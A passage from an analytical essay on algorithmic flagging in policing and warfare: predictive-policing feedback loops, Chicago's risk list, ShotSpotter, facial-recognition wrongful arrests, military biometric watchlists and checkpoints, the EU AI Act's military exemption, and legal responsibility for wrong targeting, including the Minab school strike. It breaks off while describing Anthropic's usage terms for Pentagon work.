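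The comparison would have to be large. If a tool reduced the share of strikes that harm civilians from one in seven to one in ten, researchers would need about 900 strikes with the tool and 900 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Airwars' Somalia comparison had 217 strikes in total. The Iran campaign was easily large enough, and Maven's logs may still contain the flags, but investigators would have to find out who was in thousands of damaged buildings. That becomes harder as survivors move away and crews clear the rubble.

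## What predictive policing shows about checkpoints, watchlists and detention

Police departments have used software to flag people and places for more than a decade, and some have let outsiders study the results far more closely than any army has. Chicago's police gave one research team the arrest histories of 873,281 people. These studies are most relevant to military flags that lead to actions short of a strike, such as stopping, searching and detaining people. Someone whom soldiers wrongly detain will usually survive and be able to dispute it, so the error has some chance of being discovered.

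### Two districts with the same amount of crime

Two districts, North and South, have the same amount of crime. The police have 60 old records from North and 40 from South because they used to patrol North more. New software sends the only patrol each night to the district with more records, so it always goes to North. The patrol comes across a crime every second night and records it. Just as many crimes happen in South, but nobody is there to see them. After a year, North has about 242 records and South still has 40. All of these records are true, but the software now rates North as six times as dangerous as South.

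In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for this feedback loop in Oakland, California. They compared police records of drug arrests with estimates of drug use based on a national health survey. Two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city, although estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly. Lum and Isaac then ran the arrest records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate for white residents. When they assumed that the extra patrols would find 20 percent more crime and fed those crimes back into the algorithm, its forecasts concentrated increasingly on the places it had already chosen.

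This was a simulation, and the 20 percent was an assumption. Drug possession is also unusually prone to the feedback loop, because police mostly find it by looking, whereas burglary victims usually call them. But HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, a reply to critics, points out that even records that were representative at the start would become unrepresentative if patrols found additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them.

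A less extreme rule would send patrols to each district in proportion to its records, so that North gets 60 nights in 100. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this rule by treating each record as a coloured ball in an urn. The colour of a randomly drawn ball decides where the patrol goes, and if the patrol finds a crime, another ball of that colour goes in. The chance that the next record comes from North is (60 × 0.5) / (60 × 0.5 + 40 × 0.5), or 60 percent, although North's true share of crime is 50 percent. In the long run, North's share of patrols settles at a random value, most likely between 50 and 70 percent. The probabilities depend only on the starting records, so collecting more data does not correct the initial bias.

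If patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to one district and 11 percent of visits to the other, the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the second, but this can take a very long time. If the districts start with equal numbers of records and the software never deletes any, the second district's records must grow about 30-billion-fold before it gets 90 percent of patrols. The shift is much faster if the software gradually discards old records. In a simulation that did this with Oakland data, one district should have received 57 percent of patrols, but within 1,000 days the model was sending it nearly all of them.

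Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because reports come in from both districts wherever police patrol. If reports and patrol discoveries count equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the same Oakland district about 60 percent of patrols, which is only slightly wrong. They also propose correcting for the loop by discounting discoveries from places that police visit often. If 90 of 100 patrols go to North and half the patrols in each district find a crime, North has 45 new records and South has five. Discarding 90 percent of North's and 10 percent of South's leaves 4.5 for each.

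Later studies give a more mixed comparison between predictive software and human planning. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, reports a randomised trial in which an algorithm chose the patrol areas on some days and analysts chose them on others. According to *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026), the trial found no significant racial difference in arrests but did not examine what happens after long use. The 2026 study's own simulation, of 300 days in Baltimore, found feedback loops both in predictive software and in the simpler maps of crime "hot spots" that it replaced. The software was fairer and more accurate over that period, but its bias grew faster. In some versions the bias led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods. Feedback loops are therefore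 a reliable danger, but the direction of the bias depends on the city and the records.

### A list of likely victims

The Chicago Police Department's Strategic Subjects List, introduced in March 2013, shows what can happen when nobody has decided what a flag is for. The first version estimated who was likely to be murdered. It counted how many of the people arrested with someone were later murdered, then did the same for people arrested with those associates.

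Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated the list for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in *Predictions put into practice* (2016). They compared the 426 people on it with former arrestees who had similar backgrounds and fairly similar scores but were not on it. People with similar scores could be left off because each district had its own quota and staff had some discretion over the names. Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's risk of being shot or killed over the following year. Only three of the city's 405 murder victims were on it. People on the list were 233 times as likely to be murdered as the average resident, but more than 99 percent of them were not murdered that year.

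District commanders received the names without specific guidance on what to do with them. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at command meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts told officers to contact the people on it, either by visiting them or when they happened to see them. Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no violent criminal record, was one of about 400 people on the list. Lum and Isaac report that a police commander came to his home in late 2013 to warn him not to commit further crimes.

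People on the list were also 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting. The police explained that when a shooting happened, they looked at the list for possible suspects. The number is uncertain because it comes from nine arrests in one group and five in the other. Saunders and colleagues could not rule out that the list had led to more shootings, though they thought it unlikely. The police's explanation is more informative than the number because it shows that officers were choosing suspects from a list of people who might need protection. The developers later reported much better predictions, with 29 percent of the top 400 names involved in gun violence within 18 months, but a better forecast would not have settled whether an officer should offer help or make an arrest.

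### Alerts that become a reputation

Chicago also used ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *OIG Finds That ShotSpotter Alerts Rarely Lead to Evidence* (2021) examined 50,176 alerts over 17 months. Police recorded evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them (9.1 percent of all alerts, or 10.9 percent of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome). Some of the other alerts may also have been responses to real gunfire, because someone can fire a gun without leaving evidence that police find.

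More worryingly, some officers later cited the frequency of alerts in an area as part of their reason for stopping or patting down a person there. A single alert concerns one place and one moment, but a count of past alerts applies equally to a gunman and to a neighbour walking home. The count also depends on where the microphones are. In Detroit, they cover about a third of the city, in the neighbourhoods police consider most prone to gun violence, according to BridgeDetroit, so the other two-thirds cannot generate an alert.

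SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, objects in *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* that a proper analysis must look more closely at the alerts that led to evidence or a gunshot victim. The objection is fair, because reaching one victim sooner may justify many wasted trips. A study of Chicago and Kansas City that the National Institute of Justice summarises found that police responded faster to alerts than to emergency calls and took no more enforcement action, but solved no more cases. The Manhattan Institute (2025) considers the benefits for investigations proven but the effects on crime unclear. None of this helps a person whom police search because of alerts about other people.

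### When a face match becomes the case

In the most recent American evidence, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. This figure doesn't give an error rate, because there is no matching count of the searches police ran or the guilty people they found. But the cases show how police come to treat a lead as grounds for arrest.

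In 2024, police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud after a face recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the department's policy allowed officers to treat a match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit in November 2026. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The detective denies wrongdoing, and there has been no verdict.

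A witness's identification may not independently corroborate a facial recognition match, as an earlier Detroit case illustrates. Police ran video of a carjacking suspect through facial recognition and put a photo of Porcha Woodruff in a line-up, where the victim picked her. The software had selected Woodruff because she resembled the suspect, and a witness may pick her for the same reason. A judge dismissed her lawsuit in August 2025. Her lawyer said investigators should have kept investigating. Detroit police no longer arrest people on a face match alone, and they have also restricted arrests based on line-ups, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

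Other plaintiffs allege that police did not look for evidence to corroborate a facial recognition match, or hid evidence against it. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that North Dakota police treated a match as sufficient grounds to arrest the woman, who then spent six months in jail. In the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), Robert Dillon alleges that Florida police arrested him for a crime in a city he had never visited and concealed evidence that would have cleared him. These claims are unproven, but a court can order the police to produce the evidence that would settle them.

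### Biometric watchlists in Afghanistan

American forces took the idea of a searchable population much further than any US police department. Over two decades in Afghanistan they collected biometric data, such as fingerprints and iris scans, from "friends and foes alike", as the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, put it. *Tracking and Targeting* (Karimi, 2025) argues that the United States and its partners treated everyone in the country as a potential target. Collecting from everyone avoids one problem with arrest records, which contain only people police chose to arrest. But soldiers still chose which villages to sweep, and that choice could bring back the feedback loop.

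A fingerprint match could be valuable evidence. During one sweep, soldiers scanned more than a hundred men of military age, and the fingerprints of a 22-year-old who said he was a student reportedly matched prints from a cache of bombs found the previous year. An Afghan court convicted him, according to an account that PogoWasRight reposted. A fingerprint on a bomb part is much stronger evidence than sharing a district or an old arrest with a suspect because it connects a person to a particular object, but it does not show when or why the person touched it.

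Matches made from a distance were weaker. *First Platoon*, a 2021 book by the journalist Annie Jacobsen, describes a farmer on a tractor whom a surveillance system mistook for the leader of a bomb-making cell. An operator who knew the leader's face doubted the match, and the military called off an air strike. In the extract that flyingpenguin's *Lessons of Afghanistan* quotes, the operator blames the error on the farmer's hat and the light around dawn. Human review worked in this case because the operator could recognise the wanted man, which a soldier at a checkpoint can rarely do.

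Biometric records could also be used after a shooting to defend the person who ordered it. In 2012 an American lieutenant, Clint Lorance, ordered his soldiers to fire on three Afghans, two of whom died. A court-martial sentenced him to 19 years in prison. Biometric Update reports that his lawyer and a biometrics consultant later made biometric records central to their request for a presidential pardon, which he received. Such records cannot justify a decision made without them, and the dead men could not challenge the records about them.

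### Checkpoints in Hebron

The Israeli military uses facial recognition to control daily movement in the West Bank. Amnesty International's 2023 report *Automated Apartheid* describes a system called Red Wolf at a checkpoint in Hebron that Palestinian residents must pass through to reach shops, work, schools and clinics. Amnesty says there is strong evidence that Red Wolf is linked to Wolf Pack, a large database that includes people's addresses, their relatives and whether the authorities want to question them. Soldiers can also search Wolf Pack on their phones through an app called Blue Wolf.

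A green, yellow or red signal guides soldiers on whether to let a person through, question them or arrest them, according to a news report on Amnesty's findings that Infinity Compliance reposted. So a soldier can arrest someone because of a colour without seeing the reason for it. Israel says the checkpoints are necessary because of sustained terror attacks and frequent stone-throwing in the area, CPO Magazine reports. That may justify checking people, but it does not show that the colours are accurate. Israel has published no error rate for them.

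The records are selective by design. The databases contain only Palestinians' data, according to The Times of Israel's *Israel increasingly using facial recognition to track Palestinians*, so the system could not recognise a dangerous Israeli settler. Red Wolf adds new faces automatically, and commanders reportedly gave prizes to the battalions that registered the most people with Blue Wolf. Such prizes would give soldiers a reason to photograph people nobody suspects of anything.

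The first version of Chicago's list used arrest records, so someone the police had never arrested could not appear on it. The Morning Star reports that the Hebron system denies passage to anyone who has no entry, so a gap in the database can keep a resident from getting home. Residents therefore have a practical reason to want to be in the system, although they could then get a red signal by mistake.

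### From a scan to a cell in Gaza

On November 19, 2023, Mosab Abu Toha, a 31-year-old Palestinian poet, reached an Israeli checkpoint in central Gaza with his family. Soldiers pulled him out of the line, made him put down his young son and held him in front of a military vehicle, according to Israel Hayom (2024). He says they knew his full legal name before he spoke. According to an account in the AI Incident Database, three Israeli intelligence officials later said that a program had scanned his face and found that Israel listed him as a suspect. Abu Toha says soldiers handcuffed, blindfolded and beat him, and interrogated him for two days. Firstpost reports that they then released him and called his detention a "mistake".

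The published facts suggest that the error may have been in putting him on the list, although the case is often described as a false face match. If the soldiers had his correct name, the software had probably recognised the right man. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF enhances wartime surveillance, deploys facial recognition in Gaza* reports that the military said it had taken him for questioning because of intelligence about "interactions between several civilians and terror organizations". He denies any ties to Hamas. If he was listed by mistake, perfect face recognition would have made his detention more likely, because it would have recognised him every time.

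One Israeli officer said the program had at times wrongly flagged civilians as wanted militants. The program used technology from the Israeli company Corsight as well as Google Photos, and the military first used it to look for hostages whom Hamas had taken. During the ground offensive, the military increasingly used it to find people with ties to militant groups, according to the AI Incident Database. As with Chicago's list, the change of purpose made the same kind of error much more harmful, because a false match at a checkpoint could send a civilian to an interrogation, whereas in the hostage search it would have sent rescuers to the wrong person.

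Displaced Palestinians could hardly avoid being scanned. The Lieber Institute, which studies the law of war at West Point, cites a UN report that Israeli forces ordered them to show their identity cards and undergo what appeared to be a facial scan.

Abu Toha credits his release to a campaign by journalists at The New Yorker, which had published him, and at other outlets. The New York Times report *Israel Deploys Expansive Facial Recognition Program in Gaza* describes him as one of hundreds of Palestinians the program had picked out, and probably few of the others had journalists campaigning for them. It is not publicly known whether the military corrected his entry, and if it did not, the next camera could flag him again.

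A court order does not always clear a person's name. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes an innocent man, identified only as Nick, whom Jacksonville officers arrested after a faulty use of facial recognition. The case cost him $45,000 and led a court to separate him from his daughter. A judge ordered the authorities to expunge the case, but a police report that should have been removed stayed on file. Nick could at least point to the order, whereas a person on a secret military list may not know which entry to challenge or which agency wrote it.

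### Whom to hold, and for how long

The feedback problem could also arise in detention, where the ICRC warns that software may help decide how long people are held. Suppose a force holds 200 people, and software recommends releasing 100 and keeping 100. Five of those released later take part in attacks, and the force learns of these errors. Perhaps 80 of those it kept would have gone home peacefully, but nobody can observe that while they are detained. If engineers adjust the software only for errors they can see, it will recommend holding more people next time. Ensign and colleagues note the same gap in software that predicts reoffending, where the outcome is known only for prisoners who are released.

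Their remedy for patrols is hard to apply to detention, because a commander can send a patrol to a quiet district as a test but is unlikely to release a suspected bomber for the same purpose. Detainees released for unrelated reasons, such as a prisoner exchange or a shortage of space, could provide some of the missing evidence. Researchers would need to compare these detainees' scores with what they did after release, and allow for the possibility that detention itself had turned some of them against the force.

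The Fourth Geneva Convention allows an occupying power to intern civilians only for imperative reasons of security, gives them a right of appeal, and requires periodic review, if possible every six months. A review could correct a bad flag if the board sees the original intelligence and the detainee hears enough of it to reply. If both see only a score, each review may repeat it. Time in custody can also make the case against a detainee look stronger, because a later analyst may take "detained for 12 months" as a sign that the first suspicion was sound.

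### How war changes the loop

Calls from the public give police software a source of correction that armies often lack. People in Oakland can phone the police from streets without a patrol, but residents of an occupied town may be afraid or unwilling to call the occupying army. More of the army's records then come from its own patrols, cameras and informants, which is close to the version of Ensign and colleagues' model in which one district ends up with every patrol. Patrols in a war can also attract the incidents they record. If insurgents plant bombs on the roads that soldiers use, the busiest patrol route will look like the most hostile part of the district, and a program that uses the reports will keep recommending patrols there.

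Burglars may avoid a street full of police, but an armed group can study how a force chooses whom to stop, then send couriers with clean records through the checkpoint. The ICRC warns that an adversary's deception can quickly make training data obsolete. A quiet district may therefore be peaceful, or the group may have moved there. Software that follows past records will direct less attention to the district either way, so commanders have a military reason, as well as a moral one, to keep some patrols and searches independent of the flags.

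Armies also have a reason for secrecy that the police usually cannot claim to the same degree. If an army explains exactly why it stopped someone, the explanation may help the next courier get through. An army could still let a security-cleared inspector count, as Chicago's inspector did, how many checkpoint flags led to evidence of anything, and publish the total.

### The EU AI Act and its military exemption

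The European Union has put some of these lessons into law, though only for civilian use. Since February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned AI systems that estimate a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or their personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. For example, a detective could use software to sort the evidence against a burglary suspect, but not to predict from a person's age, address and friends alone that they will commit a burglary.

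The ban covers only predictions about individuals, so software like PredPol, which rates places, generally falls outside it. The first version of Chicago's list might also have fallen outside it, because it predicted who would be a victim. The Act treats police software that predicts victims as high-risk, which means stricter duties but no ban. If the police used the same scores to predict who would shoot someone, the list could come within the ban, even with no change to the code.

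Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. One reason given in the preamble is that international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. If an army's face-matching system later goes to the police for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to that use. But the Act would not stop an EU army on operations from profiling villagers by their relatives and phone contacts to predict who will join an insurgency. The villagers would have to rely mainly on human rights law and on detention rules from 1949. Those rules set out when a force may hold a person, but they don't cover what a computer may contribute to the suspicion.

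## Who answers when people act on a wrong flag?

A military force must follow the detention rules of 1949 when it holds a villager and the rules of attack when it bombs one. It is harder to say which people must answer for a mistake when the suspicion began with software and then passed through several offices. One test is the invented strike on the flatbed truck, in the version where the truck carried irrigation pipe and the rocket unit had already left the shed.

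| Who | What they knew | What they could have checked | What they owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office that keeps the target database | Someone had reported that the unit had left | Whether any report contradicted the entry | Current records, or a visible date and source on old ones |
| Software developer | Nobody had tested the detector on farmland | Its error rate on farm vehicles | A clear warning about untested conditions |
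| Analyst | The label, the score and the entry about the shed | The age of the entry and more of the video | A real attempt to prove the label wrong |
| Legal adviser | The folder called the truck a launcher | Whether separate evidence supported that | Advice on the truck's identity as well as on the nearby house |
| Commander | The software was new to the district | Whether anyone had tested it there, and whether the strike could wait | Everything feasible to verify the target |
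| State | Its databases were old and its staff too few | How often earlier flags had been wrong | Working databases, enough staff, an inquiry and compensation |

Nobody in this chain knew that the driver was a farmer. The database office and the developer each knew something that cast serious doubt on the flag, but the people at the command post knew neither fact. How much blame the analyst deserves depends on how rushed the work was. If the analyst had ten minutes to spare, it was careless not to check the date on the entry, but if there were only 20 seconds and 40 more flags waiting, most of the fault lies with whoever set up the queue.

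### Whether a person's approval closes the responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when people and machines together cause a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in 2004 for machines that learn. Manufacturers and operators are normally held responsible for a machine because they can predict and control what it does. He argued that once a machine changes its own behaviour by learning, nobody may have enough control over it to deserve blame.

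Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in "Killer Robots" (2007). He imagined an aircraft that decides by itself to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrongly, and the commander who sent it did not choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting justly requires that someone can fairly answer for the deaths.

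Both arguments assume that nobody controlled the harmful choice. They do not apply directly to a commander who approves a flagged target, because the commander had at least enough control to refuse it. But fair blame usually requires knowledge as well as control. An officer with 20 seconds per name, no access to the raw intelligence and orders to accept the list can still refuse any target, but cannot tell which ones to refuse.

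That officer's excuse does not cover the people who wrote the orders. Filler argues that any accountability gap in military AI results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. This seems right for most wrong flags. The exception is when everyone took reasonable care and the system failed in a way nobody could have foreseen, much as a normally reliable missile might malfunction. There may then be no one to blame, but the state can still compensate the family.

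A more common difficulty is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson in 1980 called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) quotes Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan on how this happens in targeting. The person who estimates casualties may feel that the commander forced an unrealistic figure on them. The commander may believe that the strike was within the limits and that the information was good, and everyone can then blame the intelligence.

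A person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. If a pharmacist fills a bottle with the wrong drug and a nurse gives it without reading the label, neither error makes the other less serious. In the same way, the database office can be fully responsible for the stale entry and the commander fully responsible for not asking about tests. Sometimes responsibility is hard to assign simply because information is missing, as with the unreleased review of the Barisha attack.

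### Blame that falls on the nearest operator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control over the system. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Bo cites Elish's finding that as automated systems took over more of the flying in some aircraft, people still held the pilot responsible for accidents.

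The death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber test car hit in Arizona in 2018, both supports this claim and shows its limits. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had criticised the company's safety culture, which suggests that the driver took too much of the blame, but the driver had also been looking at a phone and so deserved some of it.

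Operators who expect to be blamed may also become worse at catching errors. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, point out that an officer who wrongly overrides the system will take the blame personally, whereas one who accepts a bad recommendation can blame the AI. If Elish is right, though, the officer may be blamed for accepting it too. The officer is then safest following the written procedure exactly, whether or not it catches mistakes.

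Elish's evidence comes from civilian technology. After several well-known American military mistakes, the United States punished few individuals severely. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six over the Belgrade embassy bombing. The military disciplined 16 people over the Kunduz hospital strike, without criminal charges. The Pentagon punished nobody for the Kabul drone strike. This may partly reflect a reasonable reluctance to punish people for honest mistakes. It also means that a crumple zone is only one risk, because an institution may instead decide that nobody was at fault.

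Filler wants commanders to be held responsible for the errors of the tools they use. Suppose engineers train a system in cities, where certain behaviour often signals an attack, and a commander uses it in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary farm work. On Filler's view, the failure belongs to the person who relied on the system's certification without thinking about the new setting, not to the machine. Filler also warns that senior leaders may claim not to know how a system works, which pushes accountability down to their subordinates.

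The principle needs adjusting somewhat for a platform as widely used as Maven. A brigade commander may have had no say in buying it, but can decide how much separate evidence to require before a strike. The officials who bought it should answer for how it was tested, and anyone who rewards speed is responsible for the haste that results. Amoroso and colleagues quote an Israeli source who said of the targeting division, "we are judged according to how many targets we manage to generate". By choosing such a measure, a superior affects every later review.

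The sleeping captain in Filler's naval example loses only a command. A state can impose that professional penalty without showing that the captain meant any harm, but a criminal conviction requires much more.

### When a mistake becomes a war crime

Whether an attack on civilians is a war crime depends largely on the attacker's state of mind. The table applies the main categories to the commander who approved the strike on the truck.

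| State of mind | What the commander believed | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Knew that it was a farmer's truck and meant to hit it | War crime |
| Recklessness | Saw a serious risk that it was a farmer's truck and struck anyway | Disputed |
| Negligence | Overlooked a risk that a careful commander would have seen | Generally no war crime, but a breach of the duty to take precautions and perhaps a military offence |
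| Honest and reasonable mistake | Did what was feasible to check and was still wrong | No crime |

The dispute over recklessness arises partly because courts and treaties differ. The Rome Statute, which set up the International Criminal Court, criminalises "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects, and its default rule requires both intent and knowledge. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions uses the word "wilfully", which a tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case in 2003 to cover recklessness but not mere negligence. One court might therefore convict a reckless commander whom another would acquit.

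If the commander sincerely believed that the truck was a launcher, even an unreasonable mistake can defeat a charge that requires intent. A high-confidence label from a flagging system makes it easier to sincerely believe something false, so an officer who trusts the software too much may be harder to convict than one who had doubts. Prosecutors could still ask why the officer trusted it.

Amoroso and colleagues argue that a known error rate can affect responsibility. They conclude from the 10 percent error rate reported for Lavender that Israel accepted the "virtual certainty" of attacking people it was not allowed to attack. In their view, this makes the state responsible, and the individuals involved criminally responsible to the extent that their conduct amounts to war crimes.

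Their argument is stronger for a policy than for a single strike. If one name in ten is wrong and the errors are independent, a single strike has a 90 percent chance of being aimed at a real militant. The chance that 20 strikes are all correct is only about 12 percent, and for 100 strikes it is about 1 in 38,000. Under the Rome Statute, a person intends a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. This fits a general who approves the whole list much better than an officer who approves one name.

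However, the argument could cover too many cases. Any long air campaign is almost certain to hit some civilians by mistake, even one run by careful people without software. Knowing that errors will happen can't be enough by itself, or every such campaign would be criminal from the start. The case against a general is much stronger if easy checks would have removed many of the errors and the general decided not to use them. That decision comes close to recklessness, so the dispute about whether recklessness is enough applies here too.

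Under the Rome Statute's rule of command responsibility, a military commander is liable for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes that the commander knew about or should have known about. The rule can apply to a careless commander, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. If every subordinate made an honest mistake, the commander is not liable under this rule. The software can't count as the guilty subordinate, because it can't commit crimes.

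### Heller and Bo on whether the gap is inevitable

Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law, argued in 2023 that critics of autonomous weapons hold them to an unfair standard. In wars fought by people, some deaths already occur for which nobody is criminally responsible. For example, a reliable cruise missile may malfunction, or a soldier may attack a civilian vehicle, sincerely believing it is a tank. Heller thinks a gap in criminal responsibility created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one, and he expects it to be smaller because the weapons should misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do.

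Bo accepts that the existing gap is real, but rejects the comparison. Most armies plan to combine people and machines, so errors will come from both and will often be linked. A programmer's choice of training data can mislead an analyst, who then misses the flaw by rushing. Bo also doubts claims that AI is more accurate than people, and asks how anyone could test them without statistics on human targeting mistakes. Courts and lawmakers should therefore examine the whole system of people and software, and stop treating unpunished mistakes as a fact of war.

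Bo expects problems in how criminal law treats the act, the accused's state of mind and causation. As people move into supervising roles, more of their failures will be omissions, such as not stopping a strike. Few of the people involved will have intended the harm, so courts may rely more on whether someone knowingly took a risk. They will also have to decide whether a programmer's work caused a death years later in another country. That would depend on what the programmer could have foreseen, which may be impossible to establish if the software is opaque. When Bo wrote, no court had tried anyone for a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system.

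Heller's comparison is the right way to judge whether a tool makes the problem worse, but the answer depends on what one counts. In the earlier invented example, software halved the error rate but doubled the number of wrong targets. If all of these were honest mistakes, the errors no one answers for fell as a share of strikes but rose in number. Bo is more persuasive on what to do about the problem. Long practice is a poor reason for armies to go on holding no one responsible for such deaths when software keeps better records of who saw what.

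If courts follow Bo's approach and punish lower degrees of fault, prosecutors may start with the analysts whose names are in those records, and the crumple zone would then extend to criminal liability. A risk-based offence would be fairer if it also covered officials who ordered the use of a system they knew was unreliable.

### The law applied to Minab

Outside lawyers have applied many of these rules to the American strike on the school in Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, written early in the Pentagon's inquiry, separates three questions that people often conflate in public debate: whether the strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible.

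An attack aimed at a building that is in fact a school appears to violate the rule of distinction. The United States, however, holds that a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target is military satisfies the rule, so the question is whether the belief was reasonable. The target was a fixed building, the Pentagon had years to re-examine it, and public satellite images showed its new use. Just Security therefore finds the strike hard to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, and failing to do so is a separate violation.

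Just Security's analysis divides that duty among several people. The Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the label, but Central Command's officers still had to review all the available intelligence rather than simply accept the label. The lawyers and the commander shared the duty, but a legal review based on the same stale label would not have exposed the error. Just Security takes this as a sign that the system failed more than any one person did. Because early reports described several impacts in succession, it also asks whether anyone reassessed the target before the later missiles hit, or whether staff had programmed all the missiles in advance.

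Just Security concludes that an error caused by old database entries falls well short of the intent required for a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran*, a statement issued after the first reports of the inquiry's findings, uses a broader test that counts serious violations as war crimes if people commit them deliberately or recklessly. It says the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake" and asks what those responsible knew, or should have known, about the school, but it does not accuse anyone of a crime.

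Later reporting makes the choice of test more important. If senior commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, as CNN's sources said, they knowingly took a risk. But a recklessness charge would depend on how specific and serious the risk looked, and a warning about many old records is less specific than a warning that one particular building is a school. The UN mission's view that the failure went beyond negligence fits Human Rights Watch's test better than the Rome Statute's. The United States is not a member of the International Criminal Court, which applies the Rome Statute.

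According to Just Security, a military charge of dereliction of duty is more realistic. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and wilfully or negligently failed to perform it. They would not have to prove intent to hit a school. The charge applies only to people subject to military law, which generally excludes civilian intelligence analysts and contractors' engineers.

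Criminal liability also requires a specific person. Investigators can probably identify the officer who created the coordinates, but would find it much harder to identify who let a database from the 1980s decay, or who decided that the civilian protection staff were dispensable. A court-martial of the officer alone might be legally correct and still illustrate Elish's point.

### What the state owes without a guilty individual

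A state can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. Under international law, a state is responsible for conduct that belongs to it and breaks one of its obligations. The official acts of its armed forces belong to it. A guilty mind is generally not required unless the particular obligation requires one. If US forces failed to take feasible precautions at Minab, the United States is responsible for that failure, whether it came from one careless officer or from 40 years of neglect.

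Human Rights Watch says that the government responsible must investigate, prosecute where appropriate, and make full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. According to Just Security, a credible allegation is enough to trigger the duty to investigate, even if a president does not admit fault. In July, members of Congress demanded the findings of the Pentagon's still unpublished inquiry, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

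States have paid for mistakes before. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air Flight 655, without admitting legal liability. It later paid China $28 million for the damage to its embassy in Belgrade. Both settlements followed pressure from another government. The family of a farmer killed in a poor or hostile country may not have a government to press its case, and few courts can force a powerful state to pay.

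The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm whether or not anyone had committed a crime. This would suit wrong flags well, because victims' relatives would not need to discover whether the database, the software or the analyst had failed. The state would also have a financial reason to find out what had failed. The main difficulty is that the states with the most to pay would have to agree to it. A rich state might also treat the payments as a cost of fighting quickly.

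### What suppliers owe

Companies make many of the databases, models and screens in the chain. Sari and Evans point out that the law of armed conflict does not oblige industry to make products that comply with it. The law does, however, restrict which products the state may use. An army that buys a product before checking that its use would be lawful may therefore have to choose between an expensive redesign and a risk of breaking the law.

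Suppliers are rarely criminally liable. Under the Rome Statute, someone who helps with a crime is generally liable only if they acted for the purpose of facilitating it, and a firm that sells targeting software usually has no such purpose. American law also protects many military contractors from lawsuits over design defects. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that this defence applies when the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

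The duty to warn is a sensible minimum for flagging systems, whether or not courts would apply *Boyle* to them. The developer in the truck example did not choose the target, but knew that nobody had tested the detector on farmland. Palantir's statement that it is not responsible for the underlying data at Minab is fair, but a supplier that learns users expect its software to catch stale records should still tell them if the software can't.

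### Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon

Some suppliers also restrict what customers may do. The best-documented case is Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

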